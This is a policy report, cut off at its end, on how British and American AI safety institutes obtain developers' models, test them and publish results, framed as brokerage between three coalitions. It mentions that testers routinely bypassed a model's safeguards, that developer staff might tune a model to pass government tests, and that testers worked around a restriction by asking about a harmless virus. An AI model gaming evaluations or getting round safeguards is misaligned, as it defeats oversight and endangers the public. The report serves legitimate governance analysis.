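# Government AI safety institutes as intermediaries between industry, safety and ethics coalitions

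## The institutes, the three coalitions and what a broker does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Several other governments followed. The institutes test general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

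Three groups were already arguing over what governments should do about AI. The developers and their allies mostly preferred light or voluntary rules. A second group feared mass harm or a loss of human control over advanced systems. A third pointed to discrimination, surveillance and unfair dismissal that AI was already causing. An institute needs the developers' cooperation to see their models, and it works on the public's behalf, so it might help these groups exchange what they could not easily exchange themselves. Whether the British and American institutes did so, and whether their later renaming mattered, depends on what the institutes are, what each group wanted and what mediation would look like in practice.

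### What the institutes are

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave. All three are technical institutions inside government whose mandate covers only the safety of advanced AI, and they have no regulatory powers. Other departments handle the rest of AI policy.

The institutes' central activity is safety evaluation, which uses sets of tasks to show what a model can do and how it behaves. By May 2024 the UK institute had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, and carry out long sequences of actions on their own. It had also tried to bypass models' safeguards through prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking. Araujo and colleagues place three functions around this work: research, the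 development of standards, and cooperation with other governments, companies and the public.

The British government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) said that the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

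Araujo and colleagues think this weakness helped the institutes by keeping them small, quick and out of the political fights that come with regulating a large industry. They also think that government status helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused to cooperate voluntarily risked stronger enforcement later. That second advantage lasts only while companies believe that a government might legislate.

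The same study names three challenges. The first is specialisation. Some critics said that the institutes' tests covered bias and fairness poorly, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a workplace or a benefits office. Others, many of them American interest groups, complained that any focus on safety would harm innovation and competitiveness. The second challenge is redundancy, because standards bodies and international organisations already do some of the same work. The third, closeness to industry, matters most for mediation. Regular private dealings with developers make pre-release testing possible, but they could also soften oversight or reduce support for binding rules. Araujo and colleagues recommend transparency and a strictly technical focus as protection. Transparency responds to the worry about capture, but a strictly technical focus does not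 help the critics who already think the focus is too narrow.

The names and parent departments have changed often enough to need a table.

| Country | From | Name | Parent department |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce; Frontier AI Taskforce from September 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| UK | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT |
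| UK | February 2025 | AI Security Institute | DSIT |
| UK | July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
| US | November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | Department of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| US | June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Department of Commerce, through NIST |
| US | Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Department of Commerce, through NIST |

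The July 2026 entry follows the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet from the first days of Andy Burnham's government. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how Burnham abolished DSIT and split up its work, moving the institute to a new unit around the prime minister. By October the institute and its new parent body were making joint announcements. In one of these, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government.

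The US institute has changed its name twice but kept the same parent agency. NIST (2025), the federal agency for measurement and standards, told its staff and partners in June 2025 that the renamed centre would continue to operate within it. The third name dates from autumn 2026, when President Trump said that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’*, 2026).

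### What the three coalitions wanted in 2023

In this report, a coalition is an informal set of organisations and people who share basic policy beliefs on an issue and act together to some degree.

The industry coalition was divided. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that government should consider licensing and testing requirements for the most capable models. Some critics saw this as an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, gave the White House voluntary commitments that included outside testing before release. The same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice. By contrast, the investor Marc Andreessen put both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" on his list of enemy ideas in the *Techno-Optimist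 Manifesto* of October 2023.

Apart from Altman's licensing proposal, most of this pointed to a government that understood the technology and asked for cooperation before imposing duties. An institute without powers suited that preference. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the leading companies had already pledged to give the institute's predecessor, the taskforce, priority access to their systems. The government hoped they would extend the same access to the institute.

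Members of the catastrophic-risk coalition wanted much more. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If they would not, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories also wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An institute that could test a model but not stop its release gave this coalition a small part of what it wanted, namely public money for safety research and some outside scrutiny of the models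 its members feared.

The present-harm coalition made its case most fully in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed it. Three British groups coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 48 member unions represent 5.5 million people; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the main signatories, including the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Consumers International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

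The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" at which the companies building frontier systems were shaping the rules for those systems, while the communities and workers most affected were marginalised. Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions had been "denied proper representation". The signatories also thought the agenda speculative and remote. They were concerned about workers fired by algorithms, loan applicants profiled by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and small businesses and artists squeezed out by a few large companies. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were themselves using AI in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. This is awkward for any government institute, because its own employer would be causing the harm.

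The signatories demanded "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in any work that followed. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. Not all of them thought a seat was enough. Amnesty International (2023), which warned against letting speculation lead the summit, was also campaigning with the European Digital Rights network for European Union legislation to protect human rights, including those of people on the move.

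In 2023, two of the three coalitions had prominent members who wanted binding law, but both governments created bodies that could not make or enforce it. The UK institute's founding paper did include bias and discrimination among the things to evaluate, which gave the present-harm groups grounds to seek the institute's attention from the start.

### Where the division is too neat

Two of these camps had been drifting apart for years before Bletchley, though some researchers thought the distance was partly imaginary. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) examined the divide between scholars of "near-term" and "long-term" AI problems. They found a "fuzzy split" resting on several disagreements: how much uncertainty a person will tolerate before acting, what counts as evidence of a future risk, and whether policy made today will still matter once the technology has changed. Someone can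 agree with the long-term camp on one of these and disagree with it on another.

They also argued that the problems are connected. Surveillance, job automation and military uses of AI may well grow more disruptive as models improve, and damage from them can leave a society less able to cope with something worse. They feared that policymakers would start to treat a quarrelling field as a collection of interest groups and discount all of it. Their example was nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley entrenched a caricature of the field. The open letter of 2023 reads in part like the quarrel they had hoped to prevent, although the grievance behind it was more concrete than a difference of theory, because its writers had been left out of the discussions.

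Some organisations also fit the scheme badly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement of May 2023, so they belonged to the industry coalition by trade and to the catastrophic-risk coalition by declared belief. Mozilla makes software but signed a letter against the dominance of big technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the AI safety institutes' methods, but the UK founding paper listed it among the organisations whose work on societal impacts the new institute would build on. Standards bodies, cyber-security agencies and many academic computer scientists belong to no coalition. The three labels are still useful for distinguishing three sets of demands, but they work less well as a membership list. Evidence that "the industry" or "civil society" accepted something should therefore come with the names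 of those who did.

### The policy broker

The idea of a policy broker comes from the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith. Their 1993 book *Policy Change and Learning* presents it as part of the advocacy coalition framework, a theory of how policy on a contested issue changes over a decade or more. In this theory, coalitions compete to shape policy. Their members may work in companies, campaign groups, universities, newspapers or government agencies, and each coalition is held together by three layers of shared beliefs. Deep values almost never change. Beliefs about what the problem is and who should deal with it change rarely, usually after an outside shock. Opinions on detail, such as where to set a threshold or how to report an incident, change most easily.

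A broker mainly tries to keep the conflict between coalitions within acceptable limits and to find a compromise they can accept. Senior officials, commissions and courts can all act as brokers. Sabatier put brokers and advocates on a continuum, since many brokers lean to one side and many advocates care that the system keeps working. He and Jenkins-Smith thought that opponents learn from each other most readily in a forum with enough prestige that experts from every side feel obliged to attend, where professional norms govern the discussion and accepted data and methods can help answer the question. A government laboratory that measures what AI models can do seems a promising candidate for such a forum, provided that experts from all three coalitions come.

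### Two other ways to read an institute

People who write about the institutes often use the language of mediation, but they usually mean work that is narrower than brokerage and that an institute could do without easing any dispute between the coalitions. Araujo and colleagues describe cooperation as the institutes' role "as a bridge between governments, industry, and society". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that its institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" for confidential information, because developers lacked clear channels for telling government about their systems, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell one another. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop where participants suggested that institutes could coordinate third parties, as well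 as evaluate models and develop standards.

On one rival reading, an institute is a neutral supplier of technical facts that measures, publishes and leaves the argument to others. The British founding ministers encouraged this view when they promised to move discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical" and towards the empirical. But somebody has to decide what to measure. An institute that spends its year on cyberattacks and none of it on hiring software may report every result impartially and still have taken a position on which harms deserve the state's attention. The AI Security Institute also says on its website that it works with researchers, developers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed", which goes beyond supplying facts.

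The other reading makes an institute a member or client of one coalition. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith allow for this, because they expect coalitions to include agencies. An institute might be a client of industry, dependent on developers for access to models and careful not to lose that access. The present American mandate gives this version some support. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* presents the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and charges it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies abroad. Or an institute might be part of the catastrophic-risk coalition, drawing its staff from that coalition and sharing its research priorities. Both can be true at once, as when developers and safety researchers agree on what to test and nobody else has a say.

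All these readings predict frequent contact between an institute and frontier developers, so the plentiful evidence of such contact does little to decide between the readings. The informative cases involve groups that an institute does not need for its daily work, or occasions when pleasing one coalition would mean losing the trust of another.

### Four tests of brokerage

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith offer the concept of a broker but no checklist, so the four tests below are this report's own. Each test applies to all three coalitions.

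Contact comes first because the rest depends on it. An institute passes if it deals regularly, and on known terms, with organisations from each coalition while its plans are still open. Advisory seats, published responses to a consultation or joint research would be evidence of this. It would not be enough to invite organisations to a single event, or to give developers signed agreements and named contacts while unions and civil-rights groups get a public email address.

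Acceptance means that each coalition treats the institute as a legitimate party even when it dislikes the result. A developer shows acceptance if it keeps submitting models after an embarrassing finding, as does a rights group that defends the institute's budget while complaining about its priorities. An institute fails if any coalition ignores it, campaigns to replace it with another body, or sees it as an opponent's tool, but criticism alone doesn't count as failure.

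The institute should also produce something that each coalition uses, such as a test result, a method, a piece of software or a guideline. This use has to be visible in what the coalitions do. For example, a company might repair a safeguard, a campaigner might present a finding to a parliamentary committee, and a union might rely on an evaluation when it negotiates over workplace software. The coalitions need not agree on why the product matters. Stix and Maas borrow from constitutional law the notion of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties settle a practical question without resolving their deeper disagreement. A shared test of AI models could work in that way. An institute fails here if its products address the questions of only one or two coalitions.

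The hardest test is whether the institute's work changed an organisation's position. Passing it requires a dated statement of what the organisation wanted before, a different one afterwards, and evidence connecting the change to the institute. The order of events proves little, because elections, lawsuits and alarming incidents also change minds. The change should also bring coalitions closer together. If only the institute has moved, towards whichever coalition was strongest, that counts against the institute. According to Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's theory, three years is long enough for positions to shift on details such as how to report a dangerous capability, but too short to expect basic beliefs to change. The absence of a change is therefore weaker evidence against brokerage than a documented change would be for it.

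An institute looks like the neutral supplier if every coalition uses its findings but the findings change nobody's position. If it passes the test only with the developers, it is better described as a "client".

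## How the institutes get access to developers' models

The British and American institutes have no legal powers, so they have to give companies a reason to cooperate. Developers supply models and some of their engineers' time. In return, they get skilled testing and some government knowledge they could not buy, and they can say they have accepted outside scrutiny. Officials and companies have made several such agreements since 2023 and have kept most of the terms private.

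### What each side gives

The UK institute (AISI) began by testing models remotely. The model stayed on the developer's computers, and testers connected to it, set it tasks and studied the responses. Their findings depend on the version they test. In November 2025, AISI published results on a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testing an early version gives the company time to fix the problems testers find, although further training may change how the model behaves.

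Testers also want versions of the models without safeguards. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal does not show whether the model could have helped. According to NIST's May 2026 press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Some companies also contribute labour. In a blog post published the same day, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft promised to develop test methods, datasets and workflows with NIST.

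In return for access, Microsoft wanted help with testing for national-security risks. It wrote that such testing depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. A company can hire virologists and hackers, but it cannot easily find out what a government knows about hostile weapons programmes. The American agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across government take part through a task force that the centre convenes.

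Microsoft also hoped to build public trust. A developer can tell customers that a government examined the product before they could buy it. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in the documents that accompanied o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A developer that declines to give an institute access can still release its model without the institute's testing, as several did in early 2024. It may have to explain its decision to journalists.

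### The promises of 2023

The British arrangements go back to May 2023, six months before the institute existed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak in Downing Street, and each agreed to let the British government test new models before release. In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Officials had agreed this wording with the companies but not the technical details, and TIME reported that relations became strained when they tried to work those out.

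The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, alter it and examine its inner workings without the developer's help. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and giving the weights to one government would have invited requests from other governments. Officials soon realized that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had planned, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

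Testing on the companies' own computers created another difficulty, because employees might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed to keep classified information out of their prompts. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that his colleagues could work around that restriction by asking for help with a harmless virus, since a model that gives detailed advice on one could do the same for a dangerous one.

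Ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, joined a session on safety testing at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023. The chair's statement on the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records that participants acknowledged that someone should assess new models before and after release, and that governments planned to invest in these assessments. No company committed to giving a particular model to a particular institute. Under the statement, each government also had a role in testing models developed in its own country, and most of the companies at the session were American.

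Ministers described the outcome in stronger terms. Sunak said governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. In December, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told a committee of MPs that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

### The access dispute of spring 2024

In February 2024 the institute announced that it had begun testing models before release. Two months later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind, and not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, had given it pre-release access. In a newsletter summary of the story, the Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful public model, without letting the institute test it first.

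Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. People at other laboratories worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to their releases.

The Center for AI Safety concluded from the episode that AI companies should not be trusted to keep safety promises that conflict with their business interests, and it called for legal requirements. But some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had promised anything. One suspected that the only agreement was the Bletchley session, which contained no specific commitments. Someone replying on the newsletter's behalf reviewed the evidence and concluded, more cautiously, that the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but had not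 broken any specific commitment published in writing. None of the companies that Politico approached had denied making a promise, which supports this view.

The case is stronger against OpenAI and Anthropic than against Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic made their commitment at a Downing Street meeting in May 2023, and Sunak announced it publicly. Meta was not at that meeting. Its public commitment to Britain was the Bletchley statement, and the passage in it about models developed within each country gave Meta's argument some support.

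The dispute reached Parliament in May 2024, when the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern that the reports, if true, would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust, according to *Computer Weekly*. The committee asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release. By then, the institute was using milder language than Donelan had. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published that month, said the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations" but did not mention when the evaluations would happen.

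Access then improved. Later in 2024, Perrigo reported in *Jade Leung*, a profile of the institute's chief technology officer, that the institute had completed two pre-release tests, one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three before launch: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra. In an October 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, put the total at more than 30 but did not say how many of those tests came before release.

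Three months later an MP asked Narayan whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The public might therefore not learn of another refusal like those of 2024 unless a company or a journalist disclosed it.

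### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements on 29 August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company. The institute would receive major new models before and after public release, carry out joint research on testing and reducing risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The two institutes had agreed in April to share access to models, so a company that dealt with one could expect to deal with both. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, adds that the memoranda were not legally binding.

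Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the agreement and said that testing should happen "at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. California's legislature was then considering a bill on catastrophic AI risks, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) discussed the agreements in the context of that push for regulation. Companies facing a possible state law may have found a voluntary deal with a federal laboratory more attractive.

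The agreements led to some changes in the companies' products. NIST (2025) drew attention in September to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they made after joint American and British testing. The companies' accounts are better evidence than a count of tests, because they come from those who had to fix the problems.

On 5 May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST said that the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026), a news-agency story in the Miami Herald, identifies those partnerships as the 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, citing Politico.

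Only the two press releases allow a comparison of the old and new terms. In 2024 NIST wrote of safety risks and of working closely with the UK institute. In 2026 it wrote of national security and of understanding "the state of international AI competition", and did not mention the UK institute. The reasons officials gave for the exchange changed more than the exchange itself, which still included testing before release, research and feedback to the developer.

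Microsoft reached its agreement with the UK institute on the same day in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* fills only a few lines. The partners would study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. The institute had signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind the previous December. (The British government's 2025 memorandum with Anthropic, on public services, was a different kind of deal.)

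### What the public can read

The Bletchley statement is the only one of the five main undertakings available in full. For the others, the public has to rely on what the parties chose to announce.

| Date | Parties | Public record | What it contains on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | UK government; OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Prime minister's speech | "Early or priority access" for research and safety |
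| November 2023 | Governments and ten companies at Bletchley | Full statement | Testing should take place before and after release; no company promises a model |
| August 2024 | US institute; OpenAI, Anthropic | Press release | Major new models before and after release |
| May 2026 | US institute; Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Press release | Evaluation before release, in classified settings where needed |
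| May 2026 | UK institute; Microsoft | A short announcement from each side | Joint work on testing Microsoft's models; no stated right to see them before release |

The announcements leave out the details an outsider would need to judge how independent the testing is. They do not state how many days the testers get, whether a company may read or delay a report before publication, whether it must respond to a serious finding, or how either side can end the arrangement. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from May 2026, notes that the administration disclosed neither the details of the agreements nor any controls it might impose after a bad result. In August, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but had not released the document or the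 measures they would use.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because describing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers and companies have designs to protect. Neither concern seems to apply to a clause on notice periods or on who approves a publication.

### Does voluntary access make an institute dependent?

An institute that needs a company's permission to do its main job has a reason not to offend that company. Irving conceded as much to TIME, saying, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs." He thought such a relationship was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the arrangement in May 2024 because testers could see a model only if its developer agreed. A House of Lords committee recommended stronger governance and transparency in the institute to guard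 against capture, according to the UK government's reply to the committee.

If the institutes depend on the companies enough to affect their work, we would expect them to ask for less access than they need, keep quiet about refusals and soften their findings. The evidence differs for each of these three behaviors.

The companies had a sound security reason to refuse to share model weights, and the testers could do their planned work without them, so the dispute does not prove that the government asked for too little. Still, TIME's reporter took it as an early lesson in who held power, and officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. A refusal may matter more later. Irving said that some experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour were possible only inside the companies, at least with the access the institute had in early 2025. He added that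 the institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them.

The British government's silence about refusals fits the dependence argument better. Ministers would not tell Parliament which companies had given access, citing commercial sensitivity as one reason. This silence protects companies that refuse from embarrassment, which is almost the only consequence of refusing.

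There is less evidence that institutes soften their findings to keep their access. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint test of a version of Claude and reported that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. Despite this unflattering report, Anthropic let the UK institute test Opus 4.5 before release a year later. However, this is only one company, and it advertises its concern for safety. TIME also noted that the institute often doesn't publish its results or say whether a company has acted on them, so nobody outside can check whether it withholds the worst ones.

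Developers also depend on the institutes to some extent. They want knowledge that only governments have, and a company that refused testing while its rivals accepted it might face awkward questions. Clark, who had found pre-deployment testing difficult in 2024, later called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA.

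### Would compulsion work better?

The usual reply to the dependence argument is that a law would give the institutes access to more models but make developers less helpful. Parliament could require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it would be much harder to write a law that made engineers explain a strange result, build a version without safeguards or volunteer a weakness that the testers had missed. A company under a legal duty might route every question through its lawyers and supply only the minimum.

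The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 and the supply of models without safeguards support part of this reply, because they show that voluntary cooperation can be extensive. They do not show that a law would have ended it, because neither country had one. The European Union, which has legal powers over general-purpose models, offers the nearest comparison. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* raises a separate objection that mandatory tests could slow American developers and help large companies shut out open-source competitors. This objection would apply even if every company cooperated fully.

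The first argument for compulsory access is the failure of spring 2024, when three leading developers released models on their own schedules despite what ministers had announced. The timing of the American deals is another. OpenAI and Anthropic signed while California was considering its bill. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed while the White House was considering an order that would have required approval before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order that followed in June 2026 called for voluntary access of up to 30 days. Both sets of deals are consistent with Araujo and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the prospect of stronger enforcement helps an institute negotiate.

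Fear of a British law can hardly explain Microsoft's agreement with the UK institute. In January 2025 the government promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*. Ministers were still promising legislation that July. But on 28 April 2026, when an MP asked about compulsory safety assessments, Narayan answered that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament). Microsoft announced its agreement a week later. However, it was negotiating with Washington at the same time and may have treated the two as a package.

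There is little evidence that either mandatory or voluntary access works better, and the two can be combined. A law could set a minimum, such as notice of a coming release and access to the model for a fixed period, and leave more in-depth work to voluntary agreements. It could also require an institute to publish the names of companies that refuse, which would discourage refusal without forcing any company to hand over its weights.

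### Coalitions with nothing to trade

The institutes depend on developers more than on the safety or ethics coalitions, because they need access to developers' models to do their job. A trade union or a civil-rights group knows a good deal about how automated decisions affect people at work or in a benefits office, but an institute can test whether a chatbot helps people make bioweapons without speaking to either group.

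The catastrophic-risk coalition is somewhat better placed, because some of its members do research that the institutes use. The UK institute paid Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, to interview researchers about the automation of their own work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, sits on the advisory board of the institute's Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced that the two developers had also joined the project in February 2026. The campaigners who want a moratorium have no such role. They can criticise an institute or lobby ministers about it, but they control nothing that it needs.

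Outside researchers can also work with an institute through grants. In October 2024 the UK institute invited researchers from universities, industry and civil society to apply for up to £200,000 each. Unlike developers, who negotiate over what the institute may examine, applicants compete to answer a question it has already chosen.

Both institutes therefore easily pass the test of contact with the industry coalition, or at least with its large developers. They meet these developers regularly under signed agreements, while a model is unfinished and the company can still change it. Almost no one outside the agreements knows their terms. The agreements provide no comparable contact with the safety and ethics coalitions, so that contact depends on a decision to consult them.

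The agreements also affect which harms an institute can study, because they cover a handful of companies' general-purpose models. Testing whether a recruitment system rejects disabled applicants would require access to that system and to the employer's records, which none of these agreements provides. The UK institute's work with Microsoft on conversational AI in sensitive situations is close to the concerns of the present-harm coalition, but the partners named in the published plan are a government body and a developer, with no organisation that represents the people affected.

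## How private tests become public findings

Once an institute has access to a model, it has to choose which risks to test, when to tell the developer about a weakness and how much to publish. The developer and the institute's own government can influence these choices.

### From the test to the report

Governments have made some of the biggest decisions about what to test. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the US centre to evaluate Chinese models, and federal officials chose chemistry as the subject of a test the centre developed with the company Scale AI. The institutes' staff design the tests within such limits.

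US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes then called themselves, describe how they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their technical report on the model. Staff first ran a trial version on a small set of practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in their own prompts or software that might make the model seem weaker than it was. After correcting these, they ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote their report. They were still finding and fixing a few bugs in the tasks at that late stage.

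The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. They published on 19 November, so Anthropic knew the initial findings at least four weeks before the public did.

A finding can also reach the public through a system card, which the developer writes and publishes with a model. The developer decides how much of an institute's work to include. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that both institutes had tested the new Sonnet and that METR, a non-profit evaluator, had made its own assessment. By April 2026, Anthropic was including a separate section on external testing in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

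Nothing published about the access agreements shows whether a developer is allowed to change or delay an institute's report, but the institutes do hold material back. UK AISI tested Sonnet's knowledge of biology but did not publish the results. In February 2024 it had announced that it would publish selected findings and leave out proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. A developer presumably has some say over what counts as proprietary, which would give it influence over the text even without a formal veto.

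Governments can also intervene. The US government halted publication in June 2026, but NIST still published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that July.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, late 2024

The joint test of Sonnet covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the testers asked the model questions with known answers and gave it software tools and a goal to pursue in a simulated environment. Specialists also watched it work, and machine-learning experts tried to prompt it into bypassing its safeguards.

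For biology, the American team used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research. PhD-level biologists had already answered the questions, so the testers could compare Sonnet's scores with theirs. Without tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than the biologists on everything except reading tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

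The American team's cyber test could not rank Sonnet against the best comparison model. Sonnet solved 32.5% of the 40 public challenges and the comparison model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. The institutes estimated uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks, which gives roughly seven percentage points for this test. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and found the opposite order at "apprentice" level, with 36% for Sonnet and 29% for the best comparison model.

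To test skill in AI development, the American team asked the models to improve other machine-learning systems. A score of 100% meant matching the best human improvement. Sonnet averaged 57% and its closest rival 48%. On the British tests, Sonnet led by 66% to 64% in software engineering and by 47% to 35% in general reasoning. The clearest result concerned the safeguards, which both teams got past either routinely or in most cases.

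The institutes warned readers not to take any of these findings as a sign that the model was safe or ready for release. They had examined a few subjects in a short time, and expected users to find further ways to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards.

Two coalitions made use of the work. Anthropic could tell customers about the outside testing. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for regulation of advanced AI, treated the biology and safeguard results in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* as alarming and as a reason to value the US institute. The safeguard result supports that reading better than the biology result, in which Sonnet without tools performed about as well as models already on the market. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on OpenAI's o1 that covered the same subjects except safeguards.

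### DeepSeek, September 2025 and May 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights. The US centre can run these models on computers it controls without asking the company, so DeepSeek cannot threaten to withdraw access if it dislikes the findings.

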